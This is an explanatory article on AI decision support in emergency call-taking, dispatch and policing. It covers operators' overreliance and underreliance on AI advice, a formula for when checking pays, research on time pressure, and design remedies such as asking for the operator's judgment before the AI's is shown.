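# Designing AI decision support for public safety so that operators check its advice

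## Who uses these tools, and the two ways people misuse AI advice

AI decision support in public safety is software that recommends an action, scores a risk, raises an alert or drafts a document while a person formally makes the decision. That person, the operator, may be a 911 call-taker, a dispatcher, a paramedic, a police officer or an analyst watching camera feeds. Operators often have only seconds to act, so it matters whether they check the software's advice against other evidence or simply accept it. Agencies and vendors can influence this by choosing when the advice appears, how it is worded, how many false alarms to tolerate, who may overrule the tool, and what operators must answer for afterwards.

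### One emergency call, step by step

A 911 call-taker may get a call about an elderly neighbor who has stomach pain and has stopped answering questions. US call-takers handle more than 240 million calls a year, according to Chen and Ma (2026), in *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*, and many centers lack more than a quarter of the staff they need.

In some places, AI handles calls before a person picks up. An assistant in Jefferson County, Colorado, processes up to 40% of calls on the administrative lines, according to *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), an overview from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). New Orleans uses AI to screen some duplicate calls about vehicle crashes when no call-taker is available, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911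 dispatchers* (2026). These systems deal with the caller directly, and nobody accepts or rejects a recommendation during the call. They therefore raise different problems from decision support, where an operator decides whether to act on the software's advice.

A person answers the neighbor's call, and speech recognition software transcribes the conversation live. Nashville's emergency communications department has had such transcripts since June 2024. If the caller speaks another language, similar software translates. According to CISA, Orleans Parish and other centers process these calls 70% faster with the software because they no longer need an outside translator.

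The call-taker works through a protocol, a set sequence of questions about the address, the problem and the safety of the scene. Triage prompts are on-screen suggestions about what to ask next or how to classify the call. APCO International, an association for emergency communications staff, announced in September 2026 on its page *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* that it is putting its protocols into an assistant made by the company GovWorx.

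Alerts are harder to ignore. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, software detects certain keywords in a call and notifies a supervisor, who can then monitor the call live. Cardiac-arrest alerts flag calls in which the patient's heart may have stopped, so that the call-taker can coach the caller through chest compressions. Researchers in Copenhagen tested one of these alerts in a randomized trial with dispatchers. Seattle's fire department began using AI on live medical calls in 2023, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). It did not tell the public for more than two years, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

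The call-taker's classification then goes to a dispatcher, who decides which units to send and how fast. The dispatcher may also see a risk score, which estimates, for example, how likely the patient is to deteriorate. Some police agencies pair gunshot detectors with cameras that read license plates, so an officer may receive an alert about a vehicle before anyone has called.

By the time an ambulance crew hears about the neighbor, several people have relayed the description. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US ambulance clinicians in June and July 2025, and 19 described information getting worse on its way from caller to crew. One compared it to a game of telephone. Another said New York's dispatch categories put a hurt toe and an amputation under the same label, and recalled calls for abdominal pain that turned out to be full cardiac arrests.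 The stomach pain call in the example could therefore realistically go wrong with or without AI.

The clinicians in these interviews rarely used AI at the scene, though some searched the medical literature with specialized tools once treatment had begun. Crews used general-purpose chatbots after the patient had reached the hospital, to review the diagnosis or write the report. Drafting reports with AI is riskier than it looks, even though the emergency is over, because a paramedic may sign a draft with the wrong drug dose and make that dose part of the official account.

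### How common the tools are in late 2026

The most recent figure comes from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Carey (2026) reported in *Survey* in December 2026 that 42% of 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI. This figure combines all three groups, so a center whose call-takers see prompts on every shift counts the same as one whose managers are still comparing products. On this survey, the share of centers where operators act on AI output today can't be higher than 42% and is probably much lower. The figure is also only a rough gauge because the respondents were individuals, while the 42% refers to centers.

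A different 42% figure, in circulation since 2025, is easy to confuse with this one. In an earlier survey of emergency communications centers, 42% were not yet using AI but wanted to, according to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, an article by the chief executive of Carbyne, which sells call-handling software. Among centers that had adopted AI, one in four used it for live transcription and 19% for translation. Only 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants.

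Staff seem to want that order of adoption. The respondents in Carey's story thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. So the typical operator who uses AI on a live call in 2026 probably sees text on a screen, with no explicit recommendation. The text still needs checking, because if the transcript has the wrong street name and the call-taker copies it into the dispatch record, the ambulance goes to the wrong street.

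### Overreliance and underreliance

Operators can misuse a tool's advice in two ways. Overreliance is following the advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is ignoring or rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following good advice and overruling bad advice. For example, if an alert on an emergency call reads "possible cardiac arrest," an operator who follows it when the patient is not in arrest is overrelying on the tool, and one who dismisses it when the patient is in arrest is underrelying on it.

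| | Call-taker follows the alert | Call-taker overrules the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alert is right: the heart has stopped | Appropriate reliance. The caller starts chest compressions. | Underreliance. The patient lies untreated until the crew arrives. |
| Alert is wrong: the patient has fainted | Overreliance. The caller presses on the chest of someone whose heart is beating. | Appropriate reliance. The call-taker goes on asking questions. |

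The same categories apply to missing alerts. If a patient's heart has stopped but the software gives no alert, a call-taker who rules out cardiac arrest for that reason is also relying on a tool that is wrong.

The table sorts decisions by outcome and omits how the operator reached them. A call-taker who accepts every alert without thinking lands in the top left cell whenever the tool is right. Suppose a tool gives 100 pieces of advice and 90 are correct. An operator who accepts all of them makes 90 good decisions and catches none of the ten errors. A more skeptical colleague who catches five of the errors but rejects eight pieces of good advice makes 87 good decisions. An agency that tracks only overall accuracy can't tell whether the colleague did worse in practice, because that depends on how much harm the errors would have caused and whether the five caught included the patient in cardiac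 arrest.

One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for evidence. The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when cockpit computers had taken over much of the work of navigating and detecting faults. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues, who named it, distinguished two errors that follow from it. A pilot makes an error of commission by acting on a false cue that other instruments contradict, and an error of omission by missing a real problem because the automation gave no warning. The call-taker who trusts a blank screen is making an error of omission. In the same decade, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described the opposite failure, which they called disuse, and named false alarms as a common cause.

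Overreliance can occur without automation bias, and the difference affects what a designer should do. For example, a call-taker may follow bad advice because a supervisor requires it or because no other evidence is available. Training people to be more skeptical would not help in either case.

Ambulance staff worry about both overreliance and underreliance. Nine of the 25 clinicians who spoke to Hou and colleagues raised concerns about overreliance or loss of skill, especially among newer colleagues, and one paramedic feared that AI would make crews complacent. An emergency medical technician described how underreliance might start, saying that if a device loses its connection in the field, "no one's ever going to take it out again." These clinicians had seldom used AI on a live response, so we can't tell from their expectations how often either failure happens.

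Three numbers describe how often a tool is right. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calls are cardiac arrests. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the tool flags, so a tool that flags 80 of the 100 arrests has a sensitivity of 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, so if it leaves 9,702 of the other 9,900 calls unflagged, its specificity is 98%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are real, which here is 80 out of 278, or about 29%. Call-takers experience the positive predictive value. Most of the alerts they see in this example are false, even though a specificity of 98% sounds excellent.

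### Why a person in the loop may not be a check

The usual safeguard against bad advice is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that nothing happens until a person approves it. Mark43, which sells software to police and other agencies, found overwhelming support among US first responders for AI with human oversight (Security Today, 2026). But requiring approval only establishes who has authority. To check the advice, the operator must also have something to compare it with and make the comparison.

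Call-takers often have little to compare the AI's advice with. Some of the keyword alerts that CISA lists come from the automatic transcript, so if the software transcribes the caller incorrectly, the alert and the transcript will contain the same error. The call-taker can check the alert against the caller's own voice, which is independent evidence, but rereading the transcript adds nothing new. Translations are harder to check. A call-taker who speaks no Spanish can't judge a translation from Spanish directly, and can only ask the caller to repeat or rephrase and see whether the answers are consistent.

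Hou and colleagues cite research in which people who monitored an automated system noticed its failures more slowly than people who did the task themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Approving advice is closer to monitoring than to doing the task, so giving a task to software and keeping a person to approve its advice may weaken that person's ability to notice the failures they are there to catch.

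*When the machine thinks for us*, an opinion piece in FireRescue1 by Brian Schaeffer, the fire chief of Columbia, Missouri, describes an imaginary scene in a command post. Deployment software uses five years of data to recommend a staffing plan for a downtown event. A veteran officer knows of a new construction site, an overlapping festival and a lane closure that the data leave out, but goes along with the plan because the system approves it. The example is useful because the officer has everything needed to check the plan, including the authority and the relevant facts, and still doesn't check it.

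Operators may also never learn that they approved a mistake. Chen and Ma report that supervisors and quality reviewers manually examine fewer than 10% of calls, so no one will point out most wrong acceptances unless the harm is obvious enough for someone to trace it back. The operator is still responsible. Nine of the 25 ambulance clinicians raised liability, and one pointed out that a paramedic who follows a mistaken AI recommendation would still be held accountable for it. Fear of blame could make paramedics check more carefully, but it could just as easily teach them to do whatever is easiest to defend afterwards, which may be following the software.

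### Scrutiny is different from slowness

Scrutiny means testing a recommendation against other evidence before acting on it. This usually takes some time, but a longer pause before responding doesn't necessarily mean the operator is being more careful, since it could also come from a slow screen, a second call or hesitation. A call-taker can look at "possible cardiac arrest" for ten seconds and accept it without thinking of anything that would confirm or contradict it. Another can ask "Is he breathing normally?" and have useful evidence almost at once.

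People can easily believe they have checked something when they have only gone through the motions, as happened during call-taker training in Nashville. Chen and Ma built a training system there in which AI plays the caller and then grades the trainee against the center's protocol; it has no access to live calls. One trainee reported a system error after receiving no credit for verifying an address. In the recording, the trainee asked for the address, heard "123 Main Street" and moved on. The protocol called for confirming the spelling, asking about cross-streets or comparing the answer with map data, but the trainee believed that asking for the address was the same as verifying it. Operators can make the same mistake with an "accept" button, because clicking it feels like reviewing the advice and leaves a record that looks like a review.

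Operators still need time to check AI advice. Hou and colleagues cite studies in which people who had enough time after receiving AI advice evaluated it better and followed it less blindly. But four of their own interviewees thought AI would take too long to use in the field, particularly if they had to verify its output against another source. Response-time targets add to the time pressure. Simply adding a delay gives operators a chance to check, but it slows care for every patient, including those for whom the advice was right. A prompt that points to one quick, independent piece of evidence, such as whether the patient is breathing, might lead operators to check more in less time.

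## When checking is worth the time it takes

A call-taker who stops to question an alert may catch a mistake but may also reject good advice, and the caller has to wait either way. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often each outcome happens and how much harm it causes or prevents.

### The arithmetic of a check

The trade-off fits into a short formula with five quantities, all for a single decision:

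- *e* is the chance that the tool's advice is wrong.
- *c* is the chance that a check catches the error when the advice is wrong.
- *f* is the chance that a check leads the operator to overturn advice that was right.
- *H* is the harm of a wrong action.
- *D* is the harm of the delay that the check causes.

An operator who accepts everything causes an average harm of e·H per decision. An operator who checks still lets some errors through, which costs e·(1 − c)·H. Overturning good advice adds (1 − e)·f·H, and the delay adds D. Checking is the better policy when its total is lower, which simplifies to:

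e·c·H > (1 − e)·f·H + D

The left side is the harm checking prevents and the right side is the harm it causes. Suppose a check catches half of the tool's errors (c = 0.5) and overturns good advice 2% of the time (f = 0.02), and a wrong action does 100 units of harm. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, checking prevents 5 units of harm per decision and causes 1.8 through mistaken overrides, so it is worthwhile if the delay does less than 3.2 units of harm. If the tool is wrong only 2% of the time, checking prevents 1 unit and causes 1.96, so it does more harm than good even with no delay.

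In the second case, checking does harm even though it catches half of all errors. Because 98 of every 100 recommendations are right, the operator has 49 times as many chances to spoil good advice as to catch bad advice. If checking caused no delay, it would break even at these values of c and f when the tool is wrong about 3.8% of the time, which is f divided by (c + f). A rule that operators must check every recommendation could therefore start doing harm after a software upgrade makes the tool more accurate, even if the operators check as well as before.

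An average error rate can also hide large differences between easy and hard cases. Suppose the tool that is wrong 10% of the time is wrong on 2.5% of routine calls, which make up four-fifths of the total, and on 40% of the rest. Checking only the harder calls prevents a net 3.8 units of harm per call, averaged over all calls, compared with 3.2 for checking everything. It also delays one call in five instead of all five. This only works if operators can tell which calls are hard, for example because the caller's description doesn't fit the alert.

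The delay can harm people other than the patient. In a center that is short of call-takers, spending ten extra seconds on one call may make another caller wait ten seconds longer for an answer. D should include that harm too, although nobody handling the first call will see it.

### A cardiac arrest and a database match

For simplicity, the formula uses the same H for the harm of following wrong advice and the harm of rejecting right advice, but the two are rarely equal in emergency work. If H₁ is the first harm and H₂ is the second, checking is worthwhile when e·c·H₁ > (1 − e)·f·H₂ + D. The table applies this version to a fast decision and a slower one, using made-up values.

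| Decision and check | e | c | f | H₁ | H₂ | Checking pays if D is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac-arrest alert: ask about breathing | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 5 | 100 | 1.2 |
| Database match: look at the photo again | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 100 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Database match: call the agency that holds the record | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 100 | 20 | 1.7 |

The value of e for the cardiac-arrest alert comes from the earlier example, in which only 29% of alerts were real. A check could catch many errors, but they are relatively minor, because chest compressions on a beating heart usually do much less harm than leaving an arrest untreated. If every ten seconds without compressions does 2 units of harm to a patient in arrest, a ten-second question does about 0.6 units of harm on average, because only 29% of the patients are in arrest. That is within the limit, but a check that takes longer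 than about 20 seconds would do more harm than good. The call-taker may be able to avoid most of the delay by asking about breathing while the caller gets the patient onto the floor.

Before an arrest based on a database match, by contrast, an officer can usually take the time for a slower and better check, such as calling the agency that issued the warrant and comparing birth dates or fingerprints. Suppose facial recognition software links a man at a traffic stop to a photo of a wanted person. Arresting the wrong man would do serious harm, whereas police who let the right man go can often find him again. A few minutes' delay does little harm if he is waiting calmly, though it could do a lot if he is armed or about to flee. The value of e could also be far above 2%. When few of the people scanned are wanted, many of the matches will be false, for the same reason that most of the cardiac-arrest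 alerts in the example were.

Looking at the photo again may be a much worse check than the table assumes. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 members of the public to decide whether pairs of photos showed the same person. Comparing two faces is easier than searching a database. Participants saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds and gave an answer. They then saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer.

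Participants were right 65.3% of the time on their own and 78.9% with the system's help. They would have done better by accepting every decision. With H at 100 in the formula, their checking added 13.4 units of harm per decision, not counting any harm from delay. To get 78.9%, they must have rejected at least 14% of the system's correct decisions, so f was at least seven times the 2% in the worked example.

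An officer at a traffic stop could do better than the participants, who couldn't look at the photos again after seeing the system's decision and had no evidence other than the faces. But *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2017) found that people were worse at comparing faces when they had less than four seconds per pair. An agency that shortens a check to reduce D may therefore also lower c and raise f, to the point where the check isn't worth making.

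### How often people follow wrong answers

The formula shows when operators should check, but people may not check even when it is clearly worth the time. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* with seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

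Shaw and Nave put a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each puzzle. Participants could consult or ignore it, and they typed in their own final answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, selected at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation in both cases. The researchers could therefore tell whether participants who followed the chatbot were following good or bad advice.

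Study 1 tested 359 people in a university laboratory. The 121 who had no chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

Participants could tell good advice from bad, but not well. Their override rates are rough proxies for c and f, and put c at about 0.20 and f at about 0.07. At those values, checking breaks even when the advice is wrong about 27% of the time. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so their checking was worthwhile. Checking of the same quality would do harm with a tool that is wrong 10% of the time.

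Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Supervisors therefore shouldn't take an operator's confidence as evidence that they have checked the AI's advice.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The results fit that description, but they don't show how much thought went into each answer. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and participants without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who accepted "10 cents" may have checked it and independently made the same mistake.

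### What a 30-second limit changed

Many people expect time pressure to make this worse, because a hurried person has less time to notice that something is wrong. Shaw and Nave tested this in Study 2 with 485 people, most of them online. They randomly assigned 228 people to a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle and gave the other 257 no limit. Everyone could use the chatbot except on one puzzle, which served as a baseline.

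The time limit clearly reduced accuracy, from 46.9% to 32.6% on the baseline puzzle and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the puzzles with the chatbot. Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3% of the time) as without it (74.6%). They followed its right answers less often with the limit (67.4%) than without it (80.3%). The limit's effects on these two rates didn't differ significantly, so these results are not good evidence that hurried people become worse at telling good advice from bad.

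Timeouts make it harder to interpret how often people followed the chatbot. Shaw and Nave counted a puzzle as wrong if time ran out. If they also counted it as not following the chatbot, some people who meant to accept its answer but didn't type it in time would appear to have rejected it. In that case, the real tendency to accept wrong answers could have risen under time pressure.

A further analysis pooled these two studies with a third, in which Shaw and Nave tested pay and feedback. It covered only puzzles on which participants consulted the chatbot and the chatbot was wrong. Under time pressure, people rejected the chatbot's answer and found the right one in 6.2% of cases, a drop of about 12 percentage points. They rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong in 13.8% of cases, a rise of about 8 points. Time pressure roughly tripled the odds of following the chatbot rather than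 correctly overruling it. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval running from almost no change (1.03 times the odds) to a nearly tenfold increase (9.88 times).

The following rate in Study 2 stayed nearly constant, but c fell by about two-thirds under pressure. People still rejected some wrong answers, but often didn't have time to work out the right one. How far this applies to emergency work depends on how many options the decision has. If an alert offers only two, arrest or no arrest, rejecting a wrong alert gives the right answer. If the software suggests one of dozens of call categories, a call-taker who rejects it still has to find the correct one, and may not have time.

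### Experiments in which pressure increased reliance

Medical specialists relied more on AI when they had to hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images. Almost all were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They judged 20 images on their own, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a 10-second countdown.

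The researchers calculated how much weight each person gave the AI on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, someone who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and answered 30% would score 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

The pathologists may have been partly right to give the AI more weight when rushed, because they had reason to trust themselves less. Their unaided estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI's help, the average error was about 12 points in both conditions.

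Rosbach and colleagues also looked for clear cases of automation bias, in which wrong advice overturned a right judgment. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing. They found 19 such cases in 280 assessments without the countdown and 19 in 280 with it, about 7% each. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few to give that difference much weight. Over the whole experiment, the advice corrected 29 wrong judgments and overturned 38 right ones, even though it reduced the average error. Whether the AI helped therefore depends on whether the exact percentage or the 25% cutoff matters more for the patient.

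*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger effect. Online participants played doctors who choose medicines for sick aliens by applying logical rules shown on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In the second of two experiments, with 316 people, each participant worked either with timers or without them throughout. Participants who saw the recommendation together with the puzzle followed 41% of the wrong or second-best recommendations without timers and 59% with them.

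These participants spent 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76, and their average score was only slightly lower, at 0.74 instead of 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Participants who had no AI scored 0.51 with timers and 0.66 without. Overreliance rose, but where delay is harmful, saving that much time could justify the small loss in accuracy.

Another group had to answer each puzzle before seeing the recommendation. Under time pressure, they followed 44% of the wrong or second-best recommendations, compared with 59% in the other group. They took 55 seconds per puzzle, 14 seconds longer than the other group, but their score of 0.76 was not significantly better. An exploratory analysis suggests that the extra time can be more useful in some cases. Among people who tended to overrely on the AI, accuracy on hard puzzles was 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the recommendation first. This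 fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a check on hard cases was worth much more than a check on every case.

### Why the results differ

People's own judgment got worse under pressure in all of these experiments, but the results differ on whether people also followed wrong advice more often. One reason may be the time it takes to get the advice. In Shaw and Nave's Study 2, participants had 30 seconds to type a question to the chatbot, read its reply and solve the puzzle. In their alien puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues showed the recommendation on the screen, so following it was the quickest way to finish. Most alerts in an emergency center also appear without anyone asking for them, so the alien puzzles are a closer match in this respect.

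The effect of time pressure may also depend on which part of the decision people have to rush. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier work by Cao and colleagues, in which people made a judgment, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. Less time for the first judgment didn't consistently increase reliance on the AI, and less time to reconsider usually reduced it. A hurried operator who has already made a judgment may stick with it.

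Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure reliance. Swaroop and colleagues counted following a second-best recommendation as overreliance, although it earned half credit and was easy to confirm as acceptable. Someone in a hurry might reasonably settle for it, which would help explain why overreliance rose so much while accuracy hardly changed. The pathologists' estimates lay on a continuous scale, so they could reveal small shifts toward the AI that a count of accepted errors would miss. But this measure includes any change from the first estimate, regardless of direction, and people who judge the same image twice, weeks apart, will often give different numbers even without AI.

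A study of programmers shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had 40 freelance developers build web applications with AI tools in either one hour or four. They used a language model to estimate how many steps each developer would have needed without AI, then calculated the share of steps that AI had saved. The average was 45% with the one-hour limit and 31% with the four-hour limit, a significant difference. The share of code that came from AI and the developers' ratings of their mental load did not differ significantly. However, Padmakumar and colleagues took it as established that time pressure increases reliance and treated the difference as evidence that their measure works, so the study is weaker evidence for the effect of time pressure than it appears.

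Accurate tools are also hard to study, because they make so few errors. Hua and colleagues found that participants changed their answers more often when they had seen the faces for two seconds (17.7% of pairs) than for ten (14.8%). This may only mean that their first answers were worse and so conflicted with the system more often. Participants didn't accept significantly more of the system's errors at two seconds, but each person saw only two errors at each viewing time. After the system gave a wrong decision, accuracy fell by a relative 44% at two seconds and 31% at ten. This difference is in the expected direction, and a larger experiment might have confirmed it.

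Time pressure may also need to be severe, or the task hard, before people rely more on a tool. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) tested 45 novices who searched X-ray images for guns and knives with an aid that was right 85% of the time. Those with five seconds per image relied on the aid no more than those with ten. Rieger and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found an effect because they used tighter time limits, more reliable aids or harder tasks. People who can do a task about as well as the software have little reason to defer to it when they are rushed.

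None of these experiments tested emergency staff. The pathologists come closest, as trained professionals doing a familiar task, and those with more experience gave the AI less weight. Experienced call-takers might likewise resist bad advice better than the students and online volunteers in the other studies, but they might also reject more good advice, as the people comparing faces did. Emergency staff who are used to working fast may also keep doing so on a quiet shift, so extra time may not be enough to make them check. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and the timers did not significantly increase overreliance. One likely reason is that participants who had got used to working fast kept doing so in the untimed blocks.

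## Asking for a judgment before showing the AI's, and slowing the advice down

Operators don't always check AI advice, even when they have time. Some designers therefore add a cognitive forcing function, a step at the moment of decision that makes it harder to accept the advice quickly and without thinking. For example, dispatch software might hide its suggested priority until the dispatcher has chosen one, or show it only after a pause. Swaroop and colleagues used such a design, making some participants solve each alien puzzle before seeing the AI's recommendation.

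### An idea from medical diagnosis

The term "cognitive forcing" comes from medicine, where the emergency physician Pat Croskerry wrote about cognitive forcing strategies in 2003. Many diagnostic errors happen when doctors who know enough to get the answer right settle too early on a wrong one. Hospitals can teach doctors about this tendency, but doctors then have to remember the lesson when they already feel sure. A checklist, a scheduled pause to reconsider, or a requirement to rule out one alternative applies even when the doctor has no doubts.

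The results in medicine are mixed. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, a checklist helped medical students diagnose written cases more accurately, but training students in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors in computer-based cases. Unlike training, software can require people to complete a step every time, but it can't make them think while they do it.

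### The 2021 food experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea to AI advice and tested it online with 199 US adults. Each question showed a photo of a meal. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from about ten options, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor from about ten others.

A simulated AI suggested what to replace and what to use instead. On a quarter of the questions it failed to recognize the key ingredient and suggested replacing something that had few carbohydrates. Participants could catch the mistake by looking at the photo. The experiment compared three forcing designs:

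- **Decide first.** Participants answered without help, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
- **Wait.** A message claimed that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **Click to reveal.** The suggestion stayed hidden unless participants clicked a button to see it.

Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation giving each replacement's estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity. One of these designs also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Another condition had no AI. Each participant used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each, including three that the AI got wrong.

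| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the key ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the key ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance when people had to find the key ingredient, but those shown the AI's wrong suggestion still did much worse than those who never saw it. Wrong advice with an ordinary explanation lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points, and forcing reduced that drop by 19 points.

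Buçinca and colleagues had also expected forcing to raise accuracy over all questions, but it did not, probably because people also rejected more good advice. Judging from the published averages, when the AI was right, participants found the key ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and 67% with forcing. If the same rates held for other tools, forcing would raise accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages, but they fit the earlier arithmetic, in which checking a fairly accurate tool can do more harm than good.

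The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, but the experiment was too small to show that they work equally well. Only about 47 people used each design, and each person saw just three wrong suggestions with it. The experiment therefore gives little guidance to an agency choosing between a 30-second wait and a decide-first screen.

### Who benefits, and who objects

Psychologists call how much a person enjoys effortful thinking their need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues split participants at the median score for this trait. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the high-scoring group. In the low-scoring group, the share rose from 3% to about 6%, which was not a significant change.

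However, both groups improved almost equally at finding the key ingredient. The share who found it rose from 8% to 29% among people with high scores and from 9% to 26% among those with low scores. Forcing seems to have helped both groups notice that something was wrong, but people who enjoy effortful thinking were better at working out the rest of the answer.

Participants tended to perform best when the AI was wrong if they were using the designs they liked and trusted least. An agency that lets staff choose between two versions of a tool after a short demonstration may therefore get the one that lets more errors through. People with a high need for cognition disliked the forcing designs most, though they gained the most from them. On average they rated their wish to use these designs at 3.44 out of 5, compared with 3.75 for the ordinary ones.

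Emergency staff might put up with more inconvenience than people paid a few dollars to do online tasks. One researcher quoted by Communications of the ACM expects professionals in high-stakes fields such as healthcare to accept extra steps more readily than consumers do. That is plausible for a decision an operator makes twice a shift, but less plausible for one they make on every call.

### How early advice pulls judgments toward it

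Hiding the advice at first is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, after showing that even an irrelevant number can shift people's estimates toward it. AI advice is a stronger anchor than a random number because people have good reason to take it seriously. It can also change what they look for, so a call-taker who sees "possible stroke" while the caller is still talking may listen for slurred speech and ask less about other causes.

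In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants saw an anchor, which was not AI advice, either before or after some background information, then made an estimate. On average, estimates were 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when participants saw the anchor first, and 68% of the way when they saw the background information first. The paper reports a smaller effect size than its averages imply, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

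Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, compared judging before and after seeing advice that participants believed came from an AI. They asked 260 Spanish speakers to judge defendants in nine short criminal cases. Five witness statements in each case pointed clearly to guilt or innocence, and in three cases the AI's verdict contradicted them. One group saw the AI's verdict first, confirmed or changed it, and then rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 after the verdict had disappeared. The other group made this rating before seeing any AI verdict.

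When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI had wrongly indicated guilt, people who had seen its verdict gave an average rating of 28, compared with 18 among people who had not. Both groups leaned toward innocence, so the AI didn't reverse the typical judgment. But its verdict still influenced ratings after it had left the screen, even though Agudo and colleagues had deliberately made the cases easy.

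Moving toward advice isn't always a bias. Rosbach and colleagues note that giving advice about half the weight is generally rational when it is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. People typically give it only about 30% of the weight. The pathologists in the Rosbach experiment came close to half when they had no countdown. Anchoring becomes harmful when people give advice the same weight even though the case shows that it is wrong.

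Many public agencies show the software's assessment first. Prison officials in Catalonia, for example, use a tool called RisCanvi, which shows them an estimate of a prisoner's risk of reoffending that they then confirm or modify. According to research cited by Agudo and colleagues, officials depart from the tool's assessment only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. The low override rate doesn't prove overreliance, because most prisoners may be easy to classify. But officials never have to record a judgment of their own, so the agency can't tell whether they agree with the tool or defer to it.

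### Who should judge first

In an earlier experiment with 150 people in Spain, Agudo and colleagues studied what happens to a person's first judgment when the AI disagrees with it. Participants rated the probability of guilt in three cases as low, medium or high, and the AI was wrong about the last case. Among participants who decided first, 66% judged that case correctly before seeing the AI's verdict, compared with 37% of those who saw the verdict first.

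That difference shows how much damage wrong advice can do. But once the decide-first group had seen the advice and could confirm or change their answers, only 43% were right, compared with 34% of the AI-first group at the same step. That gap could easily be due to chance. Having judged the case correctly a moment earlier did not reliably protect people from the AI's mistake.

Only 10 of the 74 people in the decide-first group and 15 of the 76 in the other group ended up with the AI's wrong verdict. Another 67 people across the two groups settled on a medium probability of guilt, apparently as a compromise between the witnesses and the AI. Counting only the people who accepted the AI's error would make both designs look fairly safe, even though most participants got the case wrong. Emergency software often has a similar middle option, such as an "unknown problem" category, and choosing it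 may send a slower response than the patient needs.

On the two cases where the AI was right, 63% of the people who had seen its verdicts judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not. Correct advice improved people's judgments about as much as wrong advice worsened them, so an operator who decides first still needs to take the advice seriously.

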